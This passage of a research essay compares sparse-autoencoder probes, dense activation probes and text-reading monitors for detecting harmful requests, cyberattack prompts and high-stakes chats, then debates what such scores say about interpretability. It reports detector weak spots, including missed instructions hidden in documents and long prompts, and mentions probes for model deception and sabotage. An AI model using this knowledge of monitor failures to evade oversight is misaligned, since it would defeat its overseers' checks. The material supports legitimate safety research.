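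The grammar task is a partial exception. A latent that seemed to respond to ungrammatical text often disagreed with the dataset's labels, and many of the disputed sentences were indeed ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models marked 25 per cent of the labels as wrong. The dense probe also revealed bad labels, and all the classifiers were about equally accurate on the full corrected test set. But on the mislabelled sentences alone, the single latent did considerably better than a sparse probe with 128 latents, which did considerably better than the dense probe. Here, using only one latent seems to have kept the classifier from learning the dataset's mistakes.

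Probe performance rose slightly across eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, but the trend was not statistically significant. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) found a similar gap on artificial activations whose true features are known. Ordinary probes trained to detect those features had an average F1 score of 0.974, against about 0.88 for the best SAE. (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected, and 1 is perfect.) Unlike the SAEs, the ordinary probes learned from the correct labels.

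### Detecting harmful requests

Smith and colleagues studied in more depth the task of detecting whether a user's message asks for something harmful. They used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, again at layer 20. The harmful training prompts came from a safety benchmark and the harmless ones from a general collection of instructions. They also reworded prompts in various styles, some meant to get the model to comply with a harmful request and others that turned alarming text into a harmless task.

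The comparison used 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 shifted examples. The shifted examples came from different datasets, including harmless prompts that models often refuse by mistake, and used styles of rewording absent from training. Harmful prompts kept the label "harmful" whether or not the model complied, so the probes had to predict a property of the input rather than the model's behaviour.

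The dense probe's AUROC was 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the shifted data. Single latents did much worse and could not fit the training set. Probes with about 20 latents fitted the training data and were nearly perfect on new examples of the same kind, but their performance dropped more than the dense probe's on the shifted examples. This is the opposite of what the inductive-bias argument implies. Two ways of choosing the latents gave similar results.

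Google's published SAEs may have done worse than the dense probe because they were trained on general text, while the task involved chat. The team therefore fine-tuned them on conversations, which closed about half the gap. The best single latent from a fine-tuned SAE came close to the dense probe in some cases. Training new SAEs entirely on chat data worked no better than fine-tuning.

Another experiment tested the quality of the SAE separately from the limit on the number of latents. The team trained a dense probe on the SAE's approximate copy of the activations. If this probe does worse than one trained on the original activations, the SAE must have lost or distorted something useful.

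| Activations the probe used | Loss of AUROC on familiar test data | Loss of AUROC on shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Copy from the published SAE | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Copy from the SAE fine-tuned on chat | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The copy performed almost as well as the original on familiar data, but the probe's AUROC fell to about 0.95 on shifted data. Testing only on familiar data would therefore have missed most of the loss in performance.

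The comparison favors the dense probe in one respect. While preparing the data, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best SAE latents seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless examples contained questions, and the team removed this and other formatting differences before the final tests. Without the SAE, the dense probe might have learned those shortcuts and done worse after the shift. The team thought they could have found the problems another way with more time.

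### Other tests on unfamiliar prompts

Near-perfect scores on shifted data are far from typical for probes of this kind. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports that probes for malicious prompts were more than 98 per cent accurate on familiar data, but detected between 0 and 43 per cent of the harmful prompts in two unfamiliar collections, depending on the model and the training set. When the researchers replaced the harmful content of prompts with harmless content but kept the sentence structure, the probes still classified 63 to 92 per cent of the prompts as malicious.

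These results don't flatly contradict those of Smith and colleagues, who cleaned their data and trained on more varied prompts. Wang and colleagues also used a different measure, counting correct answers at a fixed threshold. If a shift lowers every score equally, many harmful prompts can fall below the threshold while the AUROC stays the same. The failures would still matter in practice, because a monitoring system has to set a threshold.

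In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested a dense probe and an SAE probe on 17 datasets of malicious and ordinary prompts, training on 16 and testing on the one left out. On Llama-3.1-8B, the dense probe's AUROC was 0.996 when training and test examples came from the same datasets, but 0.912 on unseen datasets, where the SAE probe scored 0.838. However, the SAE probe was more accurate on nine of the 17 datasets, mostly by a little. It was much less accurate on a few others, including the largest, where its accuracy was 26 per cent, against the dense probe's 63 per cent.

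On Gemma-3-27B the SAE probe was more accurate, at 76.2 per cent against 68.3. But Fomin's SAE probe could use the whole dictionary of latents, so the result is weak evidence about the benefit of keeping only a few. Fomin's analysis also indicates that latents do not always avoid spurious correlations, since they can evidently encode the peculiarities of a dataset as well as its meaning. Of the 50 latents with the largest weights in the Llama probe, 14 lost at least half their weight, or changed sign, when a particular dataset was missing from training.

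In a toy example from *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), the training data contain concepts 1 and 2 together and concepts 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3. When there are more concepts than dimensions, linear probes can fail on inputs that combine 1 and 3, and an SAE fails to reconstruct them even if it learned from the true concept values. Sparse coding recovers the concepts by searching for a small set of active ones separately for each input, instead of using a fixed encoder. So even if a dense probe does better than a sparse one on some new data, it may not be reliable on other kinds.

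### Probes against models that read the text

A different kind of test compares probes with classifiers that see only the text. These classifiers have all the evidence they need in principle, since the label again describes the text. Probes have an advantage because the monitored model has already done most of the processing of that text.

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect conversations that could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. They trained the probes on layer 31 of the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B, using conversations that GPT-4o wrote, and tested them on six outside datasets, which included medical notes, real chats and tool use. GPT-4o also labelled the test cases, and the team dropped those it labelled ambiguous. People who checked the labels mostly agreed with them, but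 the probes may still have learned GPT-4o's particular criteria for high stakes.

The competing text monitors were Llama and Gemma models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Some were prompted to classify the conversation, and others were trained further on the same synthetic data as the probes. The best probes averaged an AUROC above 0.91, similar to monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The largest prompted models, with 27 and 70 billion parameters, scored highest. The gap was clearer when the team allowed only 1 per cent of low-stakes conversations to trigger an alarm, with the best probe catching 43 per cent of high-stakes conversations and the best text monitor catching 55 per cent.

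The attention probe needs about 2 × 8,192 arithmetic operations per token, because Llama-3.3-70B's activations have 8,192 dimensions and the probe applies two weights to each. An 8-billion-parameter monitor needs about 16 billion, roughly a million times as many. This calculation leaves out the compute needed to produce the activations, which is fair only if Llama-3.3-70B is already handling the conversation.

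The probes improved quickly when trained on a few examples from the test datasets. As few as 32 examples helped, and with more, the probes outperformed the prompted 70-billion-parameter model. McKenzie and colleagues did not give the text monitors the same extra training, so this shows that probes are easy to adapt, but not that they adapt better than text monitors. The probes also made obvious mistakes. One rated a story about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit as high-stakes, but no longer did so when the researchers removed the word "emergency".

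The strongest comparison of this type from 2026 is in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). The Google DeepMind team used probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and compared the probes with three Gemini 2.5 models instructed to classify the same requests. All the test sets differed from the training data. They included conversations that became malicious over several turns, disguised attacks, and requests buried in prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens and were mostly computer code.

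The researchers combined the errors on these sets into one figure, weighting false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. The table shows this figure and the share of attacks each classifier missed in very long prompts.

| Classifier | Weighted error | Attacks missed in long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% | 13.4% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts too | 2.38% | 1.3% |
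| Best probe trained on short prompts only | 2.50% | 1.7% |
| Attention probe, trained on short prompts only | 3.53% | 87.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 3.71% | 55.4% |
| Linear probe, averaged over all tokens | 6.18% | 99.1% |

The simple linear probe failed on long prompts because it averages its scores over every token, so hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens drown out a short malicious request. Training an attention probe on long prompts solved the problem but took 22 times as much compute. The best probe trained on short prompts avoided that extra compute by using the highest-scoring parts of a prompt instead of averaging the whole prompt. How a probe combines tokens mattered far more here than any difference between the top probes and the top language models.

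Kramár and colleagues' results put the language models Flash and Pro slightly ahead of the probe, although the paper says at one point that a probe outperformed all the language models. The margins of error are wide enough that the order at the top is uncertain. The probes were clearly cheaper, costing less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models. The team also tried a combined system that uses Flash only when the probe's result is uncertain. It made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were again wide.

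Much simpler text classifiers can also be hard to beat. Wang and colleagues found that a method based on counts of words and short phrases was usually more than 95 per cent accurate on familiar data, not far behind their probes. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports a similar comparison on shifted data. On a test where harmful and harmless prompts both contained alarming words, probes on four models had AUROCs between 0.88 and 0.93, while the best word-based classifier had 0.73. On prompts by other authors, the probes scored between 0.67 and 0.84 and the word-based classifier scored 0.64. The probes still did better, but for one model the difference was only about 0.03.

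Which detector does better can also depend on the type of attack. Fomin compared the dense probe, at a similar false-alarm rate, with LlamaGuard, a language model that Meta trained to filter harmful content. LlamaGuard detected 97 per cent of openly harmful requests, and the probe detected 65 per cent. For malicious instructions hidden in documents or emails, LlamaGuard detected 27 per cent and the probe 53 per cent. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, describe earlier comparisons of probes and text monitors as mixed. Their own probes narrowly beat text monitors at a different task, detecting sabotage by the model itself.

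### The comparisons side by side

In the table, "familiar data" means new examples from the same sources as the training data.

| Test | Competitors | What the label describes | Shift | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Sparse and dense probes | Topic, grammar and other properties of a text | New languages, altered names, harder versions of two tasks | Dense probes |
| Smith and colleagues | Sparse and dense probes | Whether a request is harmful | New datasets and prompt styles | Dense probe |
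| Fomin, SAE test | SAE probe and dense probe | Whether a prompt is malicious | Each dataset left out in turn | Dense on Llama-3.1-8B, SAE on Gemma-3-27B |
| Fomin, text test | Dense probe and text filters | Whether a prompt is malicious | Datasets unseen by the probe | Depends on the type of attack |
| Wang and colleagues | Probes and word counts | Whether a prompt is malicious | None in this comparison | Probes, usually by a little |
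| *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* | Dense probes and word-based classifiers | Whether a prompt is harmful | Prompts by other authors | Probes, by less than on familiar data |
| McKenzie and colleagues | Probes and text monitors of 1 to 70 billion parameters | Whether a conversation is high-stakes | From synthetic training data to six outside datasets | Largest prompted monitors; probes level with medium-sized ones |
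| Kramár and colleagues | Probes and prompted Gemini 2.5 models | Whether a request seeks help with a cyberattack | Very long prompts, multi-turn conversations, disguised attacks | Flash and Pro, by an uncertain margin; best probes ahead of Flash Lite |

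## Why these comparisons measure access to features

No competitor in these comparisons had to explain how the monitored network produces its answers. The argument that the results therefore do not test mechanistic understanding has four steps:

1. A method's score depends only on how well its readout predicts a label.
2. A mechanistic explanation states how internal parts of a network produce its output.
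3. A method can win with no such explanation, and can lose with a correct one.
4. So the score does not measure mechanistic understanding.

Researchers debated most of these steps after Google DeepMind's team published its results on harmful requests. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, argued with Neel Nanda on X about what the results meant. Nanda leads the DeepMind team and co-wrote both early studies. Marks later copied the exchange into the comments under the team's post.

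### What the score depends on

An AUROC depends only on the labels and the order in which a method ranks the cases, not on how the method produced that order. Language models could therefore compete with probes even though they had access only to the text and not to the monitored network's activations.

The choice of label affects what the score means. If Smith and colleagues had labelled requests by whether Gemma refused them instead of whether they were harmful, the same formula would have measured how well each probe predicts Gemma's behaviour. That would come closer to testing the claim about mechanisms, though a probe can predict refusals from something that correlates with them but doesn't cause them.

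Researchers also learned things from these studies that the scores did not include. They inspected the "living room" latent and found that it ignores French, which is true of the SAE regardless of which probe performed better.

The second step follows from the definition of a mechanistic explanation, but one could object that a probe comparison still tests part of mechanistic understanding. An explanation needs components, and SAE latents are candidates. If an SAE has found the right ones, perhaps a few of them should be enough to detect an important concept.

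According to Nanda, researchers had hoped that SAEs would find concepts nobody was looking for, represent them crisply, and ideally decompose the activations completely. Nanda argued that probing was a concrete test of crispness and completeness, because a crisp, complete decomposition should have worked better than the SAEs did. Marks replied that sparse probing doesn't test either crispness or completeness.

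### How a correct decomposition could lose

A method can win without explaining the network. The probe in the toy network detected the concept perfectly although the network did not use it, and a text monitor has no information about the network's internals. It is harder to show that a method can lose despite giving a correct account of the network, but two thought experiments support this claim.

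Marks argued that even if an SAE split a language model's activations into understandable latents with nothing missing, sparse probes might not generalise substantially better than dense ones. In Marks's view, the experiments tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small set of sensible concepts, which is not a claim about SAEs or even about neural networks. Marks thought this hypothesis might have been true and was glad someone had tested it, but found the conceptual arguments for it somewhat weak.

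Demian Till had made a similar argument about the study of 113 tasks, in a comment on its summary, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*. Till gave three reasons why even an ideal SAE might do worse than a method that uses the raw activations. The study used one layer for every task, and the model may represent some concepts clearly only at another layer. It may not represent others along a few directions at any layer. For example, Till doubted that Gemma-2-9B keeps track of whether the second half of a prompt follows logically from the first unless asked to. Finally, a concept may be a combination of many simple ones. In each case, a method that uses the raw activations can still combine many weak clues.

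An example shows how much the last reason could matter. Suppose harmful requests fall into 200 equally common, non-overlapping kinds, and a perfect dictionary has one latent for each. A probe limited to 16 latents can then directly recognise at most 8 per cent of harmful requests. Goodfire's *Can SAEs capture neural geometry* describes a related difficulty. Some concepts lie along curved surfaces in activation space, and no single SAE latent captures the whole surface, although a group of latents can.

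These reasons do not explain every loss. Fomin's SAE probe did worse than the dense probe on Llama-3.1-8B even though it could use the whole dictionary, so the limit on latents cannot explain that result. According to a reply to Till, the choice of layer somewhat favoured the ordinary probes but probably did not make a big difference.

A reader of the DeepMind post proposed the other thought experiment. Suppose the model's own concept is "schmarmful intent", which has a correlation of 0.98 with harmful intent as the benchmark defines it. An SAE that describes the model correctly will have a latent for schmarmful intent. If both concepts are yes-or-no and apply to half of all requests, a correlation of 0.98 means they agree on 99 per cent of requests. The faithful latent therefore misclassifies 1 per cent of requests by the benchmark's labels, while a dense probe can use other information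 in the activations to correct some of those errors.

The gap could be much wider after a distribution shift. If the new requests include more cases where the two concepts differ, agreement might fall to, say, 80 per cent. The latent's accuracy would fall too, though the latent would still describe the model correctly. The reader compared this to a general whose foreign troops have a slightly different idea of honour. Understanding their idea helps the general predict what they will do, but is less helpful for getting them to act honourably by the general's own standards. The reader therefore suggested testing predictions of the model's future behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse after reading part of a prompt.

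Nobody has shown that Gemma has such a concept. Smith and colleagues considered a related possibility, that harmful intent is a vague notion dependent on the labellers' values, but noted that the dense probe's success would then be surprising. The probe was almost perfect even on prompts from different datasets, so whatever it detected was fairly stable across labellers. The thought experiment could still apply to Gemma, because a dense probe could assemble the human concept from pieces that the model never combines.

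### What a lossy copy leaves out

An actual SAE has a further handicap, because its latents come from the activations and its copy of them is imperfect. In symbols, write the activation vector as

h = ĥ + e

where ĥ is the SAE's copy and e is the error. A dense probe with weights w computes w · h = w · ĥ + w · e on the original activations. A probe on the copy has no access to e, so it loses whatever e adds to the prediction.

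SAE training keeps e small overall, but it does not prioritise the parts of h that carry the label. Suppose the activations have a total variance of 1,000, and harmful and harmless requests differ only along a direction with a variance of 1. An SAE that drops this direction increases its squared error by 0.1 per cent of the total variance, but a probe on the copy can no longer separate the two classes. Smith and colleagues found a milder loss of this kind when they tested copied activations, mostly on shifted data.

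The reader who imagined schmarmful intent went further and argued that an SAE probe can learn only a subset of what a linear probe can. That would be true if the copy were a linear function of h, but an SAE's encoder is nonlinear because it sets most latents to zero. An SAE probe can therefore draw some boundaries that a linear probe on h cannot, though it still cannot use information that was absent from h.

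Christopher Potts's *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), a set of notes to a rap song about interpretability research, points out that even a dictionary that reproduced the activations perfectly would not show which latents are the true ones. The usual sparsity penalty depends on the total size of the latent values, so it can be equally low for two dictionaries when one represents a concept with a single latent and the other with several. A probe restricted to a few latents might do well with one dictionary and badly with the other, though both reproduce the activations equally well.

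### From measurement to evidence

The first three steps establish that a probe score does not measure mechanistic understanding. But something that isn't a measurement can still be evidence. A wet pavement does not measure rainfall, but it makes recent rain more likely. Likewise, if a good SAE would usually win these comparisons, a loss is a reason to doubt the SAE. Bayes' rule makes the point exact:

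odds after a loss = odds before × P(loss | good SAE) / P(loss | bad SAE)

Suppose, for illustration, that a bad SAE would lose 90 per cent of the time. If a good SAE would lose 60 per cent of the time, because of the problems that Marks and Till raised, a loss reduces the odds that the SAE is good by a third. If a good SAE would lose only 20 per cent of the time, a loss reduces those odds by more than three quarters. Much of the disagreement between Marks and Nanda is about which of these cases is closer to the truth. Marks saw no strong reason to expect SAEs to help with this task.

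Nanda accepted that probing on unfamiliar data was only one of many possible uses for SAEs, but thought the loss still counted against them. Nanda argued that if the justification for SAEs is practical, they should help with tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. Smith and colleagues had similarly reasoned when they planned the project that if SAEs will eventually help with ambitious goals such as detecting deception, they should already make something new possible. In a position paper, Barez, Haklay and colleagues defend a general version of this standard, that researchers should judge interpretability by whether its insights lead to concrete decisions and interventions outside the field.

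The size of the gap also mattered to Nanda. A sparse probe slightly worse than the dense one would have been acceptable, but a large gap suggested that the SAE had failed to find the right concepts. Either harmful intent is not a real concept in the model, or the SAE is poor at finding it. Smith and colleagues gave two possible explanations for the second case. The SAE may learn the relevant concepts in a muddled form, or its dictionary may lack some of them. They suspected a mixture of causes, some of which better training could fix.

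The probe did worse on copied activations, which supports Nanda here. It could use every dimension of the copy, so a limit on the number of latents cannot explain the drop. But Smith and colleagues did not test whether Gemma itself uses the information that the copy lost.

Nanda's strongest evidence was the combination of several negative results. Nanda said that the probing results alone had not caused the change of view, and that members of the DeepMind team disagreed about how much weight to give them. Other attempts to use SAEs had also failed, including probing under different difficult conditions and "unlearning" (trying to remove knowledge from a model). Smith and colleagues added a negative result on steering and one from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, which found that ordinary probes detected deceptive behaviour better than SAE probes did. The clear successes mostly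 came from narrow or contrived tasks. Nanda argued that if SAEs were a major advance, good uses for them should not be so hard to find.

SAEs had also shown faults unrelated to probes. Some latents merge several concepts. In "feature absorption", a latent for a general concept fails to activate on certain examples because a more specific latent activates instead. Other latents fail to activate on many of the texts that fit their descriptions, as the "living room" latent did in French. These faults matter for mechanistic explanation too, because a wrong description of a part leads to wrong predictions about when it will be active.

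Under Bayes' rule, several weak results can add up to strong evidence. Three independent losses that each reduced the odds by a third would together reduce them by about 70 per cent. The actual results are not fully independent, partly because both probing studies used SAEs from the same published collection. The steering result is also disputed. According to Potts, who worked on the original benchmark, a later paper replied that SAEs can outperform simple methods.

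The DeepMind team gave basic SAE research a lower priority but kept SAEs as a tool for tasks such as investigating unexplained failures. Nanda thought most of the best applications of SAEs were in discovery and generating hypotheses. Kantamneni and colleagues wrote that they could not rule out that SAEs are useful for other tasks.

### When a probe counts as interpretability

Marks interpreted the same results differently. In the exchange, Marks proposed that a linear probe should count as a "non-interp baseline" if a researcher uses it only as a classifier and ignores the direction it finds. By this criterion, the dense probe's win showed that a task needed interpretability less than people had thought, rather than that one interpretability method had beaten another. That is a reason to expect less of the whole field, not only of SAEs. Marks agreed that faults such as poor reconstructions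 of activations count against SAEs in particular.

The same probe can be used for classification or for interpretability. Kantamneni and colleagues learned something about what their dense probe had picked up by running it over general text and noticing that it responded to punctuation. Marks accepted that this was arguably interpretability, so in that case SAEs lost credit to another interpretability method.

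Marks objected specifically to experiments in which the SAE's only role is to limit a probe to a few latents. An algorithm picks the latents, so nobody needs to understand them, and giving every latent a meaningless name would not change the score. Marks considered it a fair test if a person uses their understanding of the latents to decide which to keep or discard.

Kantamneni and colleagues ran a small test of this kind, in which a language model chose among latents. This recovered only a little of the performance lost to the shift, but the model had just eight latents to choose from and relied on written descriptions that could be wrong.

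### SHIFT and the word-deletion baseline

Marks's example of a fair test was SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming), which Marks, Rager and colleagues introduced in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They tested it on Bias in Bios, a collection of short professional biographies. The task was to tell nurses from professors, but in the training data everyone in one profession was a woman and everyone in the other was a man, so a classifier could fit the labels equally well using either profession or gender.

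The classifier was a linear probe on layer 4 of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and it used activations averaged over the whole biography. SHIFT then had four steps:

1. Use gradients to estimate which SAE latents have the most influence on the classifier's accuracy.
2. Have a person inspect those latents and judge whether each is relevant to the task.
3. Ablate the latents that the person judged irrelevant, in this case those related to gender.
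4. Optionally, train the classifier further on the same biased data with those latents still ablated.

The method needs someone to recognise a latent for gender and to know that gender should not matter, but it needs no examples of male nurses or female professors. The better score therefore depends on a person's understanding of the latents, unlike the score of an ordinary sparse probe.

However, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* reports that a much simpler method works about as well. The method deletes pronouns and gendered titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies, then trains an ordinary probe on what remains. The table gives accuracy on test data in which gender and profession are unrelated. The "worst group" is the combination of gender and profession for which the classifier was least accurate.

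| Classifier | Accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on biased data, no correction | 63% | – |
| SHIFT, 55 latents ablated | 88.5% | 76% |
| Only the 10 latents at the embedding ablated | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Only the other 45 latents ablated | 84% | 58.5% |
| SHIFT with further training | 93% | – |
| Gendered words deleted, probe on layer 4 | 86.5% | – |
| Gendered words deleted, probe on layer 1 | 93.7% | 89.2% |
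| Trained on unbiased data | 93% | – |

The embedding is the list of numbers the model starts with for each token, before any layer has processed the text, so latents there can reflect only which word is present. Ablating just ten of them achieved most of SHIFT's improvement, so much of the method's success here may have come from hiding words such as "she" from the classifier. On layer 4, where SHIFT's own probe was, deleting words worked slightly less well than SHIFT. But someone who only wanted an unbiased classifier could have used layer 1 without an SAE.

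According to the post, the problem lies more with the dataset than the method, since a task that depends on a few words cannot show whether SHIFT can separate subtler concepts. A commenter on the post argued that the experiment showed SHIFT works as intended, because ablating the latents stopped the classifier from relying on gender, but did not show that SHIFT is better than simpler methods. The commenter also worried that SHIFT might fail wherever deleting words fails. SHIFT can still reveal a spurious correlation nobody had noticed, whereas a person must already know about the correlation to choose which words to delete.

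Marks said the result lowered confidence that SHIFT would work on harder problems, but still thought it was the right sort of problem for interpretability. Researchers may sometimes have no data that separate a good way of reaching an answer from a bad one. For example, it may be hard to tell whether a model gives the answer it believes or the answer it thinks the human believes, and no list of words to delete would separate the two. Another commenter doubted that the problem would arise in practice if researchers put as much effort into creating suitable data as into interpretability.

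Marks later argued in *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability* that an insight gains support when researchers use it to solve a problem, even a toy one, that nobody could solve otherwise. Marks added in *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects* that standard machine learning is the better tool for problems that are easy to detect from behaviour. Marks and Nanda therefore agree that researchers should test interpretability on practical tasks. But detecting harmful requests was a poor choice of task by Marks's standard, because researchers have plenty of labelled examples to train a classifier on.

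### Whether interpretable latents steer better

Understandable latents might still be better for controlling a model, even if they do not make better probes. To test this, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity.

They measured interpretability by having a language model write a description of a latent from examples and then use it to predict which new texts would activate the latent. The score was the share of correct predictions. To measure steering, they added a latent's direction to the activations while the model answered an instruction. A judge model gave the answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it expressed the concept (C), followed the instruction (I) and read fluently (F). The steering score was the harmonic mean:

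3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

An answer rated 2, 1 and 1 scores 1.2, and a zero on any of the three ratings makes the score zero. A latent therefore cannot score well if it inserts its concept into an answer that ignores the instruction.

Wang, Hu and colleagues then took every pair of SAEs and checked whether the more interpretable one also steered better. Kendall's rank coefficient, which is roughly the share of pairs that agree minus the share that disagree, was 0.298. The more interpretable SAE therefore steered better in about 65 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. The association was strongest for SAEs with about 50 latents active at a time (0.54) and disappeared for those with 520 or more.

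Many latents hardly affect the output, and including them might have hidden a stronger relationship between interpretability and steering. The team therefore selected latents by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its most likely next token. Average steering scores more than doubled on all three models, though they remained below 0.4 out of 2. But the rank coefficient fell to 0.08, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.22. Among the latents that were best for steering, interpretability at most weakly predicted which SAE would steer better.

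Unlike the probe comparisons, this experiment intervenes on the network, but it still does not test mechanistic explanations. Its interpretability score measures only how well a description predicts when a latent is active, and a description can do this accurately while omitting what the latent does to later layers. The result resembles the finding that the best directions for probing are often not the best for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues limit their conclusion to automated interpretability scores and steering, and expect descriptions of latents to remain useful for other purposes, such as filtering data.

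### What the comparisons do measure

A high score shows that a dense probe can access the feature, and scores on shifted data show how well the fitted probe transfers to the kinds of input tested. These are the right measurements for choosing a detector, since the better choice is the one that makes fewer errors at an acceptable cost.

When a sparse probe does worse than a probe on raw activations, that is evidence about what the SAE latents represent. In the DeepMind study, the result counts against the claim that a few latents from its SAEs, at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, capture harmful intent as well as the raw activations do, including on new prompts. It matters for anyone who expected SAE latents to correspond closely to human concepts. One reply to Till suggested that SAEs may faithfully represent the model's own concepts but not the ones people want. In that case, they would be less useful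 in practice but still accurate about the model.

An intervention could help separate these possibilities. As Potts notes, researchers can run a network with the SAE's copy in place of the original activations and see how its behaviour changes. If Gemma refused different requests when run on the copy, the SAE would have lost or distorted something that matters to refusal, and a mechanistic account based on the SAE's latents would be incomplete. If the refusals stayed the same while the dense probe's accuracy fell, the probe would probably have been reading information that Gemma does not need in order to refuse.

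## What a negative probing result implies about extrapolation

The claim that mechanistic explanations extrapolate better than behavioural evidence is about what a network will do on unfamiliar inputs. The probes in the main comparisons were used to detect properties of a text instead. Their results can still bear on the claim, but how strongly depends on what the claim assumes and on what else had to be true for sparse probes to outperform the alternatives.

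### The premises of the claim

Written out as an argument, the claim has four premises:

1. Researchers have correctly identified the mechanism that produces a behaviour.
2. The same mechanism still operates under the new conditions.
3. Nothing outside the researchers' account takes over or changes the result.
4. The account gives a definite prediction for the new inputs.

If all four are true, the prediction is correct. In the price task, suppose researchers have found the parts of the network that compare an item's price with the two limits, and the dollar sign is then replaced with a lira sign. The researchers can predict the answer if those parts still receive the prices and nothing else in the network responds to the lira sign. A tester who has only a thousand correct answers in dollars can make the same prediction only by assuming that the currency makes no difference, and can't use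 those answers to check that assumption.

The second premise is more likely to hold for neural networks than for most systems, because a network uses the same weights for every input. But the input affects which parts become active, so the network can still process two inputs in quite different ways.

### The extrapolator's circle

Philosophers of science have studied the same kind of argument in biology and medicine. In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), Daniel Steel asked when a causal finding in one population, such as rats, also holds in another, such as people. A researcher could justify the extrapolation by showing that both share the relevant mechanism, but that requires already understanding the mechanism in people, which makes the rat study unnecessary. Steel called this problem the extrapolator's circle. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of the book, Trott suggests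 that many difficulties in research on language models are also questions about the limits of extrapolation.

Steel's solution was "comparative process tracing". Researchers first work out the mechanism in the animal step by step, then compare the animal with people only at the stages where the two are likely to differ. Late stages are especially useful to compare, because an early difference matters only if it changes a later stage.

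Steel's example was aflatoxin, a poison that causes cancer in rats but not in mice. Rats, mice and humans process it similarly in the first phase of metabolism. In the second, mice detoxify it very effectively, but rats and humans do not. Rats were therefore the better guide to humans, and nobody had to expose people to aflatoxin in a trial to find this out.

Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, replied that this does not escape the circle. Each comparison required a study of humans or human cells, and in their view that study makes the rodent study redundant. This seems too strong. A study of how human cells process aflatoxin does not show that the processing leads to cancer, and the rat experiments help to show that it does. Their other objection is harder to answer. Process tracing works only if researchers compare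 the right stages, and they may have missed a mechanism that bypasses those stages.

The circle takes an unusual form for a neural network because the target is the same network on a new input. A researcher can record everything the network computes on that input, but running it also produces the output, which leaves nothing to predict. Knowing the mechanism can still help when there are too many new inputs to run, or when they do not exist yet. Researchers can then run a sample and check that the relevant parts behave as before, although a behavioural tester could use the same sample to check the answers. Knowing the mechanism can also help when the output is visible but nobody knows whether it is right, because evidence that the usual mechanism produced it would add information that the output alone does not provide.

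Steel also warned that an intervention can change the causal structure it was meant to exploit. In one Malaysian village, an irrigation project allowed farmers to grow two rice crops a year instead of one. Landowners then had to harvest quickly, so they rented machines instead of hiring labourers, and the feasts and bonuses that had kept the labourers loyal became less common. An accurate account of the old village economy would have been wrong about the new one. Similarly, further training changes a network's weights, so an explanation that was correct beforehand may no longer be correct.

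### When known mechanisms misled doctors

Howick and colleagues' main example concerns drugs for irregular heartbeats. Doctors believed that the drugs would suppress extra beats after a heart attack and thereby reduce sudden deaths. A trial assigned 1,827 patients to one of three such drugs or to a placebo. The researchers stopped the drugs after ten months because too many patients were dying. Among patients taking either of two of the drugs, 4.5 per cent had died of irregular heartbeats or cardiac arrest, compared with 1.2 per cent of those taking the placebo. According to Howick and colleagues, the drugs had activated a mechanism that nobody suspected. The third premise therefore failed, which can happen even when each step in the original account is right.

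The second premise can fail when researchers work out a mechanism under narrow conditions. In the laboratory, St John's wort increases the activity of enzymes that break down many drugs and steroids. But a clinical study suggested that it did not lower certain steroid levels in patients, presumably because the body compensated. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) describes a similar case in a language model. An SAE feature for refusing requests, identified on chat-format text, did not generalise to ordinary web text.

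Howick and colleagues also argue that mechanisms may not behave regularly. Antidepressants sometimes worsen depression, for example, and epilepsy drugs sometimes cause seizures. This objection has less force for neural networks. The same weights and input give the same result every time, apart from rounding and any deliberate randomness in choosing the next word. An apparent irregularity therefore means the account of the mechanism has left something out.

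The same paper describes cases where knowing the mechanism did help, or could have. The drug benoxaprofen worked in trials on people aged 18 to 65 but killed some elderly patients. The liver breaks it down, and frail elderly people have reduced liver function, so doctors could have foreseen the danger. They could not have worked out the death rate, but they would have known not to rely on the trial. Howick and colleagues think mechanisms are often useful as warnings of this kind. This suggests a more modest version of the extrapolation claim, that someone who knows the mechanism can tell when past results stop being a good guide, even without knowing what will happen instead.

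### Computational irreducibility

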